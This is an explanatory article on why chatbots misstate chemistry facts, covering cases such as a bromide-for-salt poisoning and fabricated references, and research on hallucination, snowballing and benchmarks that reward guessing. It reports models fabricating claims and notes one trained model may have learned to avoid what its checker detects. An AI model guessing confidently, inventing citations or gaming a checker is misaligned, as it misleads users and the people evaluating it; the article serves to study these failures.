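The first half of that experiment is a better way to look for uncertainty than arguing with the model, because a new chat contains no earlier answer or displeased user to influence the response. Asking the same question in several new chats, with the same neutral wording, shows how much the answer varies without that influence. Some automatic hallucination detectors work on this principle. Repeating the question within one chat is less informative because models tend to keep an answer they have already given. Huang and Zhang found that models changed a stated answer less often than they would have by drawing a new one at random from their usual distribution of answers.

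Agreement between fresh chats doesn't make an answer true. Tran took the 81 trivia questions that a model still got wrong after a neutral second request and asked them again in new conversations, and the model answered none of them correctly. The model always picked its most probable token, so its answers had little room to vary, but a model that has firmly learned a wrong fact will also repeat it when sampling.

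Suppose ten new chats produce six answers calling DMF flammable and four calling it combustible. The model may lack the correct flash point for DMF, or it may have the correct one and be switching between OSHA's definition of "flammable" and the NFPA's. Repeating the question with the scheme named can distinguish these cases. If all ten answers then agree with the table of limits, the original answers differed because the question didn't name a scheme.

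## What other simple chemistry questions have chatbots answered badly?

Most recorded chemistry failures are single saved answers, so nobody can go back and ask the same model the same question repeatedly. A reader can still check the chemistry and see how much of the exchange survives, though none survives from the case that did the most harm.

### A formula with too many hydrogens

In March 2023 Josh Bloom, a chemist with more than 20 years in drug discovery, asked ChatGPT a dozen questions, including how many isomers have the formula C₄H₁₄. (Isomers are different molecules with the same formula.) ChatGPT named two, butane and isobutane. In *A Chemist Chats with ChatGPT. How Does it Do?*, Bloom (2023) gave this answer an F because no molecule has that formula. Butane and isobutane are both C₄H₁₀.

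The limit follows from counting bonds. A carbon atom forms four bonds and a hydrogen atom forms one, so *n* carbons have 4*n* places where a bond can attach. Holding *n* carbons together in one molecule takes at least *n* − 1 bonds between carbons, and each of those uses up two places. The number of places left for hydrogen is therefore at most

4*n* − 2(*n* − 1) = 2*n* + 2.

Rings and double bonds use up more places, so they only lower the number of hydrogens. A molecule with four carbons can have at most 10. Fourteen hydrogens would fill 14 of the 16 places and leave two, enough for only one bond between carbons. The atoms would then make three separate molecules, one of ethane (C₂H₆) and two of methane (CH₄), which add up to C₄H₁₄.

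The rule also works for acetone, C₃H₆O. Oxygen forms two bonds, so it can fit between two other atoms without changing the maximum number of hydrogens, which is eight for three carbons. Acetone has two fewer because of its double bond.

ChatGPT's reply would have been fully correct for C₄H₁₀, a formula far more common in training text, which may be why the model went along with a false premise. The false premise is mild, since "how many" allows the answer "none", and a grader with zero in the answer key could also have marked the reply as a wrong value.

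Bloom meant the question as a trick, and ChatGPT did well on most of the others. Ten of its 12 answers got an A or A+, although four of the 12 questions were about public controversies such as vaccines and homeopathy. It gave the correct boiling point for toluene, acidity constants for acetic and benzoic acid, and number of isomers for C₅H₁₂. It also avoided another trick by pointing out that butyric acid and butanoic acid are the same compound. The other low grade was a C for how to pronounce "phenol". ChatGPT stressed the first syllable, which Bloom says is how doctors pronounce it, so this looks more like a difference in usage than a mistake.

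Bloom printed the questions and answers, including those ChatGPT got right, but didn't give its version or ask the C₄H₁₄ question more than once.

### A drug drawn from memory

In 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to RDKit, a software toolkit that chemists use to handle molecular structures. Nicholas Runcie, a chemist at Oxford, tested it by asking for a drawing of sildenafil, the drug sold as Viagra. He reported in *ChatGPT can now use RDKit!*, a post on his research group's blog, Blopig, that GPT-4o and o4-mini-high drew the wrong molecule. A third model, o3, searched the web for the SMILES string and drew the right one. This took nearly two minutes, and Runcie estimated the cost at about 60 pence.

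Runcie then told GPT-4o to search for the SMILES string before drawing the molecule. This time the structure was correct, and the answer came much faster than o3's. He inferred that the two failed attempts had relied on strings recalled from training. GPT-4o's success once it had a string from a search is consistent with that, though he could not see directly where the false strings came from. Sildenafil's SMILES string has around 60 characters, compared with seven for acetone, so a model recalling it has many more chances to make an error.

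RDKit could not have caught the error. It rejects a string that gives a carbon atom five bonds, but it cannot check whether a valid structure is the compound the user wanted. If a model wrote CCC=O for acetone, RDKit would produce a professional-looking drawing of propanal, a different compound. Propanal is also C₃H₆O, so checking the formula would not reveal the mistake either.

The model o3 was also unreliable after it stopped searching. Later in the session it drew a set of famous drugs, and some of the structures didn't match their labels. When Runcie asked for aspirin with a chlorine atom directly across the ring from the oxygen group, o3 put the chlorine one position off. It also generated 90 benzene derivatives by choosing two different attachments from a list of ten (10 × 9), but only 45 were distinct, because swapping the two attachments gives the same molecule.

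But when Runcie mistakenly called aspirin's acetyl group a methyl ester, o3 identified the false premise and inferred what he probably meant.

Sildenafil also shows that the intermediate steps reasoning models generate before they answer help little if the starting string is false. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) found that reasoning models did far better than ordinary ones at questions about molecules when the question supplied the structure. But o4-mini-high, a reasoning model, still drew the wrong drug.

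### What three answers about DMSO left out

On 13 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Ralph Stuart asked it about the hazards of DMSO (dimethyl sulfoxide), another common solvent, and posted the answer to the chemical safety mailing list. The answer described DMSO as generally safe, listed several kinds of irritation, and recommended gloves and eye protection. A week later another member, Rossol (2022), replied in *ChatGPT and Chemical Safety* that the answer had left out the most interesting thing about DMSO, its ability to go through the skin. People who get it on their hands can soon taste it. DMSO can also carry other dissolved chemicals through the skin, so a splash may be more dangerous than the solvent alone would suggest.

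Two hours later, Stuart (2022) posted two more answers under the same title. This time he had asked about DMSO's "health concerns", then used a new button to generate a second response to the same question. The three answers covered different points.

| Point about DMSO | 13 December | 20 December, first response | 20 December, regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption through the skin | no | no | yes |
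| Skin irritation | yes | yes | yes |
| Eye irritation | yes | no | yes |
| Harm from inhaling it | yes | yes | no |
| Stomach irritation | yes | yes | no |
| Interaction with medicines | yes | yes | yes |
| Garlic-like taste | no | yes, after swallowing | no |

The middle answer was nearly right about the garlic-like taste, but it linked the taste only to swallowing. Tasting it after skin contact is the usual sign that DMSO has entered the body. The regenerated answer fixed the main omission but dropped the warning about inhalation, so a reader would have learned more from both answers than from either one alone. None of the three answers mentioned that DMSO carries other chemicals with it.

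To catch an omission like this, a grader needs a list of points that a good answer should contain and has to decide which are essential. Skin absorption is plainly essential for someone handling DMSO with bare hands, but the regenerated answer would be worse for someone worried about fumes.

Stuart had hoped that a chatbot could orient people before they spoke to an expert. The closing advice to consult a healthcare professional worried him most because, in his experience, many healthcare professionals know little about chemical exposure at work. When he asked ChatGPT where else to look, one answer recommended NIOSH and OSHA and described both as agencies of the US Department of Labor, but NIOSH belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services. The NIOSH pocket guide would not have helped either, because it has no entry for DMSO, according to CAMEO Chemicals' *Chemical Datasheet* for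 the compound.

Stuart posted the complete questions and answers, and the mailing list's archive includes their dates, so they are the fullest record of the cases here. Three answers are too few to show how often ChatGPT left out skin absorption.

### Bromide in place of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*) describes a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him. He noticed that all the advice was about reducing sodium, and decided to cut out chloride instead. For three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. He then went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and he spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre,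 while the top of the reference range is 7.3.

Bromine sits directly below chlorine in the periodic table. Bromide and chloride ions have the same charge and a similar size, so one can replace the other in many chemical uses. In the body, this similarity lets bromide pass through the channels in nerve cells that normally carry chloride and disrupt the brain's electrical activity, as Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* explains.

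Because bromide resembles chloride, the hospital's chloride test responds to both, and it showed too much chloride in a man who had given up table salt. Doctors routinely subtract chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, and the result is normally positive. Here it was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. When sodium is normal, a negative result suggests that the chloride reading includes something else.

The man told his doctors he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. They could confirm the poisoning but had no access to his conversation, so they could not check what he asked, whether he mentioned food, or what ChatGPT answered. From the dates, they inferred that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and they thought the swap was probably meant for something like cleaning.

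The doctors also asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride. The answer included bromide and mentioned that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide could be a reasonable answer for a chemist planning a reaction, but someone planning meals needs to know that bromide is toxic and that the body needs chloride to maintain blood volume and blood pressure. The surviving evidence doesn't show whether the man got a similar answer, which would be a dangerous omission, or asked about food and was told to use bromide, which would be false advice.

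Later coverage dropped some of this uncertainty. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, published in August 2025, made clear that the doctors never saw the conversation. The same outlet's later *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested replacing sodium chloride with sodium bromide. It also says the doctors asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from the diet, while the case report describes a question about replacing chloride in general. The difference matters because the missing warning is much harder to excuse if the question was about diet.

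In October 2026, Illingworth put the salt question and five common health questions to four chatbots (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, 2026). None repeated the bromide mistake. Illingworth thought the answers were good and found that the remaining problem was omissions, which a reader can't see. This is mildly reassuring about bromide, but the man's wording is lost, so no retest can repeat his question exactly. The case had also been in the news for over a year, and reports of it may have been in newer models' training data or web search results. A less famous substitution would better test whether the models have improved.

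### References that lead nowhere

Chatbots also invent references when writing about chemistry, which wastes the time of readers who search for them. Students in two chemistry courses at the University of Michigan wrote essays with ChatGPT, Claude and the university's own chatbot, then had to check every reference. Of 456 references, 47% had at least one fabricated element, typically the year, issue or volume. University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* summarises the results, which Yulia Sevryugina, a librarian, and Diego Vargas published in the *Journal of Chemical Education* in 2026.

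That result doesn't mean that half the papers didn't exist. In an earlier count from the same project, *Evaluating the Accuracy of AI Generated Sources in Scientific Literature*, Sevryugina and Vargas (2025) separated invented papers from badly cited ones. They sorted 483 references as follows:

| Reference | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real and correctly cited | 262 | 54% |
| Real, with wrong details | 96 | 20% |
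| Fabricated | 125 | 26% |

The 26% figure is still high, and it matters more because a fabricated paper leaves the claim it was cited for unverifiable, while a reader can get past a wrong volume number in a few minutes.

In the 2026 results, only 58% of the references that students could authenticate were relevant to the essay. About 31% of all references were both authentic and relevant if "authentic" covers only the 54% that were cited correctly, or about 43% if it also includes real papers cited with wrong details. The chatbots did better with prominent journals and widely discussed articles than with specialist chemistry journals.

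A newer model did better on a narrower measure. In *AskChem*, Yan, Martiniani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 answer 30 questions about the chemistry literature and looked up every DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) it cited. Without retrieval, 88.3% of the DOIs existed in CrossRef, a large DOI registry. At that rate, an answer with 14 DOIs would have one or two missing from CrossRef. The answer about catalysts for converting carbon dioxide had six, so some answers were much worse than the average suggests. CrossRef isn't the only DOI registry, so a few of the missing ones may be real.

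With retrieval from AskChem, a database of findings taken from chemistry papers, every DOI the model cited existed. This is roughly what one would expect, since the software gives the model a list of real DOIs. A real DOI can still point to the wrong paper, however. A second model judged 65.8% of the cited papers to be on topic without retrieval and 86.6% with it. This gain in relevance is less certain than the gain in real DOIs, because Yan and colleagues built both the database and the test, and because the judge saw extracted findings for AskChem but titles and abstracts for the systems that returned whole papers.

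The drop from 26% fabricated references to 11.7% missing DOIs doesn't measure progress, because the questions and the checks were different. Rates also vary widely between models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compared ten models in four fields, none of them chemistry, and found rates of invented references from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Claude Haiku 3.5 did better than Haiku 4.5, at 48.8%. These rates are probably a little high, since eight of 75 references that Naser's software had classed as invented turned out to be real. In 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't ask for references, the models gave none.

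Readers and authors miss many of the false references. The Michigan students were explicitly told to check and correct their references, but 49% of their reports still had fabricated ones in the final essay. Professional researchers miss them too. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references from papers in four large collections across the sciences and social sciences. They estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated references. To get this figure, they counted the excess over the rate of untraceable references before chatbots and extended the trend to August through the end of the year. They also tracked biology preprints with untraceable references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published journal versions.

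### Which answers people post

Apart from the reference counts, these cases are anecdotes, and people post anecdotes because they are striking, which can make wrong answers look much more common than they are. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot a simple chemistry question and 1% of the answers are wrong. If one in ten people with a wrong answer posts it, and one in a thousand with a right answer does, about ten wrong answers and ten right ones will appear online. Anyone who judged the chatbot by those posts would think it was wrong half the time.

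Bloom's test avoids some of this by including the successes. Stuart's posts are more typical, since he never published all the scenarios he tried on ChatGPT.

Selection also hides errors, because people can only post the ones they recognise. Rossol already knew about DMSO and skin, and Runcie could tell that the drawings weren't sildenafil. Stuart posted an answer that named the wrong parent department for NIOSH, but didn't remark on the mistake. Plausible wrong numbers, like Bard's upper explosive limit for acetone, are probably much more common relative to obvious errors like C₄H₁₄ than the anecdotes suggest.

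The table sorts the cases by kind of error. It includes Bard's comparison of acetone and DMF because that is the only case with a clearly wrong inference from the model's own figures.

| Kind of error | Case | Correct chemistry | Strength of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Sildenafil structure (GPT-4o and o4-mini-high, 2025) | a web search gave the right SMILES string | prompt, drawings and model names |
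| Wrong value and wrong inference | Acetone and DMF (Bard, 2023) | acetone is the greater fire hazard | full answer, version unknown |
| False premise | Isomers of C₄H₁₄ (ChatGPT, 2023) | four carbons hold at most ten hydrogens | question and answer, version unknown |
| Unverifiable claim | Fabricated references (several models, 2025 and 2026) | no such paper exists | counts of 483 and 456 references, and DOIs from 30 answers |
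| Dangerous omission | Hazards of DMSO (ChatGPT, 2022) | DMSO passes through the skin | three full answers with dates |
| Probably a dangerous omission | Bromide for chloride (ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0) | sodium bromide is toxic as a replacement for salt | no conversation log, only the patient's account and the doctors' own query |

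## Why does a model misstate facts it has met many times?

A saved chatbot answer can show an error but not its cause. The best-known general theory of why these errors occur comes mainly from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that false statements begin as ordinary statistical errors in training and persist because most tests reward guessing. *Nature* published a later version in May 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The theory explains errors about obscure facts well, but it explains a wrong flash point for acetone less well.

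### How error-free text can produce errors

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining fits a model to a very large body of text and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining and assume that the text contains no errors at all. They compare two tasks, generating a valid statement and judging whether a finished statement is valid. In the judging test, half the statements are true ones from the text and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The model passes a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

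generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of real text.

Suppose the model wrongly passes a share *x* of the errors and wrongly rejects a share *y* of the true text. Each error it passes has a probability above 1/|E|, so together these errors have a probability of at least *x*. A well-calibrated model also gives a total probability of about *y* to everything below the threshold. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that, since there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest. The model therefore generates errors with a probability of at least *x* + *y* minus the two small terms. Its judging error is (*x* + *y*)/2 because the test is half true and half false.

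Both corrections are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, which makes |V|/|E| tiny. Pretraining keeps δ low, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by scaling its probabilities up or down. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will get nearly half of the judging test wrong, so nearly all the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

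Birthdays follow no pattern that could be used to work them out, and neither do CAS numbers, apart from the check digit. For facts like these, the theory gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Counting the facts that appear once comes from a method Alan Turing devised to estimate how much a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all.

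The full bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, this takes off half a percentage point, and the 20% becomes about 19%. With a million, it takes off nearly 12 points and leaves about 8%. The guarantee is therefore strong only for very large bodies of text.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer what it can from a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. But it would predict text poorly, and pretraining rewards accurate prediction.

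### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage a model to guess when it is unsure, whereas post-training ought to teach it to abstain. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess for acetone's upper explosive limit has a 30% chance of being right, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 and abstaining scores zero. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

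Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score of a guess becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5 (lose 1) | *t* = 0.75 (lose 3) | *t* = 0.9 (lose 9) |
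|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

Kalai and his colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Telling a model to answer only if it knows doesn't always help. When they gave DeepSeek-V3, an open model, that instruction and asked for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates much less than earlier models, especially when it reasons first, but still does so.

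### Errors that are not guesses

The theory describes a model that lacks a fact and guesses, but many wrong answers may involve facts the model has stored and can't recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and counted the fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question about it. They counted the fact as known only if the model was usually right on each of four questions without the passage.

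GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third without intermediate reasoning and 11–12% even with it. The encoding figures may be a little high because a model can guess the end of a passage from the rest of it, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess. The gap between encoding and recall is too wide for such guesses to explain all of it.

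Consistent errors are another difficulty for the theory. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave models the same multiple-choice questions in several prompt formats. On Med-HALT, a medical test, more than half of the answers changed with the format, although overall accuracy stayed nearly the same. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models mostly gave the same wrong answer each time. A penalty for wrong answers discourages a model from guessing when its probability is spread over several answers, but does little when the model assigns nearly all the probability to a falsehood, because it should then answer even under a strict penalty.

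Kalai and colleagues' main inequality links a model's errors in judging statements to its errors in generating them, whatever causes the errors. It doesn't explain why a model would misjudge a fact that appears in a great many documents. They list causes other than rare facts, such as false statements in the training text and models that are badly suited to a task, but they also write that large models "seldom err on frequently referenced facts", such as Einstein's birthday. Acetone's flash point is on safety data sheets all over the web, and Bard still got it wrong.

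Researchers have found several more specific mechanisms that could produce such an error. Few of their experiments involve chemistry.

### Rare properties of a common compound

A common compound can have properties that few documents mention. The bound for facts seen once treats each question about a compound separately, so acetone's boiling point and its upper explosive limit count as two facts. The boiling point is almost certainly far more common in training text, but even the upper limit must appear more than once, so the bound does not apply to acetone. A looser version of the idea could still hold, in which a model recalls a value less reliably if it appeared less often in training.

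Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. These figures compare famous subjects with little-known ones. Explaining a mistake about acetone would require comparing often-stated and seldom-stated facts about the same famous subject, preferably a chemical.

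The variety of published values may matter as well as their number. The theory assumes that each fact has only one correct wording, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when there are several. Published closed-cup flash points for acetone differ by a few degrees, and a model trained on all of them may divide its probability among them. Each value is acceptable, but the split makes it easier for a single wrong value to be the most probable answer.

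### A familiar name

Rarity could explain why a model lacks a reliable value, but the model could still abstain. It may answer anyway partly because the name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this inside Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of open models.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite such a list as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group but not the other across all four kinds of name. A known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and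 the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine", while an unknown-name feature responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and an invented "Turquoise Submarine".

They also showed that these features affect behaviour. They artificially strengthened a feature while the chat version of the smallest Gemma model responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time, and also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. In one example, the unaltered model declined a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but the altered model invented an answer. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

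Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, has a similar mechanism. By default, it treats a question as one it can't answer, and features for familiar names switch this default off. When asked to name a paper by a particular author, the model once gave a wrong answer, apparently because the author's name was familiar.

A model might give a figure for acetone's upper explosive limit only because the name is so familiar. This is an analogy, since none of the names in these experiments was a chemical. If the analogy holds, a model should abstain less often about acetone than about an obscure solvent, even when it has no reliable value for either. This would explain why the model answers at all, but not why it gives the wrong number.

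### Facts that a model holds but does not use

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, studied questions that a model answered correctly in one setting and incorrectly in another. They asked three small open models each trivia question six times. If all six answers were right, they treated the fact as known. They then asked again with different text around the question. The mildest version added an instruction to be factual and precise. The harshest version began with three other questions, each followed by a false answer, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H.

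The table shows how often the models then got a known fact wrong, on two collections of questions.

| Model | TriviaQA, told to be factual | TriviaQA, after false answers | Natural Questions, told to be factual | Natural Questions, after false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0% | 15.9% | 8.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 15.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9% | 18.3% | 9.7% | 21.8% |

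Some correct answers became wrong when the prompt asked for accuracy. Gemma correctly named a solid with five flat faces as a pentahedron, then called it a pentagon when told to be factual. But the new prompts also included only one worked example instead of three, and that change alone could cause errors in a small model. The model may also have been unreliable on some of the facts counted as "known". A model that is right 90% of the time will still answer correctly in five random samples in a row 59% of the time.

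The distinction still seems real, because the two kinds of error responded differently to the same instruction. When Simhi and colleagues added a sentence asking for factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text", the model corrected between 9% and 51% of its errors on questions it had previously got right, but no more than about 3% of its errors on questions it had never got right.

Calderon and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They asked about each fact in two wordings, one close to the Wikipedia text and one more natural, and found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests across 13 models. This may be because they changed only the question, while Simhi and colleagues changed the text around it. It may also be because the tests compared overall performance. Ganesh and colleagues showed on Med-HALT that overall accuracy can stay the same while some answers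 change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text, but 74% when the question reversed it. For acetone, a comparable pair of questions would be asking for its CAS number and asking which compound has the number 67-64-1. This drop did not appear with multiple-choice questions, so models could recognise answers that they failed to produce.

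If a model has stored the right answer, better training should be able to bring it out, and *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning does this. A model's most probable answer can be wrong while the right one is among its improbable answers. Rewarding the model when it gives the right answer makes that answer more likely without adding new facts. The method works only if the model already gives the right answer occasionally.

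These results come from trivia and Wikipedia. They make it plausible that a model could misstate acetone's flash point in a comparison yet give it correctly when asked for it alone, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Defending the first word

After giving a wrong answer, a chatbot can also make further false statements to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The models had to decide whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98%. When they were wrong, they went on to justify the answer. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

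Zhang and colleagues then showed each model its own false claims in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. So the models could often judge a claim correctly when their earlier answer was not in the context. The original error resembles sycophancy, except that the model seems to follow the first word of its own answer rather than the user's opinion, because its training favours text that is consistent with what comes before.

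The recognition rates are better evidence of snowballing than the accuracy figures. GPT-4 was right only 17% of the time and ChatGPT 40%, which is worse than tossing a coin. But in each set, every question had the same correct answer (yes for the primes, no for the senators and flights), so a habit of starting with the wrong word would greatly lower accuracy.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the error rate to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime number questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. When the models still failed, an early mistake in the reasoning, rather than a wrong initial answer, usually led to further false claims. Many newer models reason before they answer by default, so this 2023 experiment probably overstates the problem for them.

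None of Zhang and colleagues' questions was about chemistry, and they expected snowballing mainly on problems that take several steps in sequence, such as testing whether a number is prime. Comparing two flash points takes fewer steps, but a question like "Is DMF more of a fire hazard than acetone?" still invites a yes or no before any explanation.

### A melting point for helium

The most direct evidence from chemistry comes from questions that assume a value exists. *What do Large Language Models know about materials?* (Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti, 2025) tested small open models on the melting points of the chemical elements. Helium never freezes at normal pressure, so it has no melting point, but three models with one to three billion parameters all gave one. They also gave melting points for elements that decay too quickly to be measured. Larger models gave more correct values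 for other elements but were no better at leaving the missing ones blank.

The prompt made this mistake more likely. It began with the value of pi and the melting point of ice, each given as a number in a fixed format, so another number was the natural continuation. The models were also base models, without the post-training that teaches a chatbot to decline to answer. Ehrenhofer and colleagues report that false values can become less common if the prompt allows "NaN" (not a number) as an answer or includes helium as an example of a NaN answer, but they don't say by how much.

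Acetone has a value for every standard property, so a plain question about one of them contains no false premise. A question that also specifies conditions can contain one. For instance, someone might ask for the explosive range of DMF vapour in air at 20 °C, but DMF gives off too little vapour at that temperature to form an explosive mixture. A model that answers with the published limits for hot vapour has accepted the false premise, much as ChatGPT did when it named two isomers of C₄H₁₄.

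### Split names and numbers

A model processes tokens instead of individual letters or digits, which can make simple tasks harder. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Models typically split the word into D, EEP, SEE and K, so they don't process each letter separately. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, could still do the task by spelling out the word, and it correctly counted one D.

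Tokenizers also split chemical names and SMILES strings into pieces. Ehrenhofer and colleagues counted the tokens in each element's name for ten models. "Iron" and "silver" were always single tokens, while rarer names were often split, especially by models with small vocabularies. They suggest that a model has to assemble a split name from its parts and that this can go wrong. Single tokens may also have a drawback, since "iron" picks up associations from phrases like "iron will". Both ideas are plausible, but Ehrenhofer and colleagues didn't test whether models gave less accurate melting points for elements with split names. Such a test would also have to account for rarity, because names that split tend to be rare.

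Splitting text into tokens probably matters more for SMILES strings than for boiling points. One misplaced character among the 60 or so in sildenafil's SMILES string changes the molecule, while acetone's boiling point, "56", is short and common enough to be a single token in many vocabularies. I think token splitting is the least supported explanation for errors about acetone, because the evidence for it is a letter-counting puzzle and a count of tokens.

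### False claims in chemical reasoning

Reasoning before answering helps with recall and reduces snowballing, but the written reasoning can itself contain hallucinations. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (July 2026), Li, Ren and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave four reasoning models twelve kinds of task, such as drawing a molecule from a description or working out which starting materials would make it.

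The check relied on functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give a compound its typical behaviour. In acetone, the group is a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen. A program extracted every functional group mentioned in a trace and used RDKit to look for it in the molecules in the question, the model's answer and the answer key, if there was one. If the group was in none of them, the claim counted as fabricated. A trace that mentioned acetone's "acid group" would fail, because acetone has none. This kind of check is less ambiguous than most, because a structure either contains a group or doesn't.

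The best of the four models fabricated about one claim in seven. To find the source of the fabrication, Li and colleagues compared successive training stages of one model, Chem-R, using 16,107 responses from each.

| Training stage | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After training on worked chemistry examples | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that rewards the answer | 22.6% |
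| After further reinforcement learning that also checks the trace | 4.3% |

Rewarding right answers alone didn't reduce fabrication, because a right answer got the same reward whether the reasons given for it were true or false. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about tests that score an honest "I don't know" no higher than a wrong guess. In the last stage of training, the model got the reward for a right answer only if its trace contained no fabricated group, and the rate of fabrication fell by about four-fifths without a loss of performance.

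That drop is promising, but it comes from one training run on one model. Li and colleagues used the same program for training and measurement, and it recognises only certain phrasings, so the model may partly have learned to avoid claims that the program detects. After this training, the model wrote its complete answer inside the trace more often (22%, up from 14%). It may have been choosing a structure early and then describing it instead of reasoning towards it.

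On 3,300 tasks that asked for a molecule from a description, Chem-R was exactly right 41% of the time, but nearly a third of those right answers had at least one fabricated claim in the reasoning trace. These claims had little influence on the result. When Li and colleagues replaced the functional groups in the trace with wrong ones, 5% of right answers became wrong, compared with 41% when they did the same to the question. Partial SMILES strings, the parts of the trace that are hardest for a person to read, had more influence, so the model was using some of what it wrote.

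Many of the study's tasks supplied the molecule's structure in the question. If a model names a chemical group that isn't in that structure, the error doesn't come from lacking a rare fact, and giving the model a database record would not necessarily help. The study doesn't measure recall of properties such as flash points.

### What could have happened in Bard's answer

Nobody examined the model behind Bard's comparison of acetone and DMF, so any explanation of its errors is inferred from one saved text. The wrong argument and the wrong figures probably had different causes.

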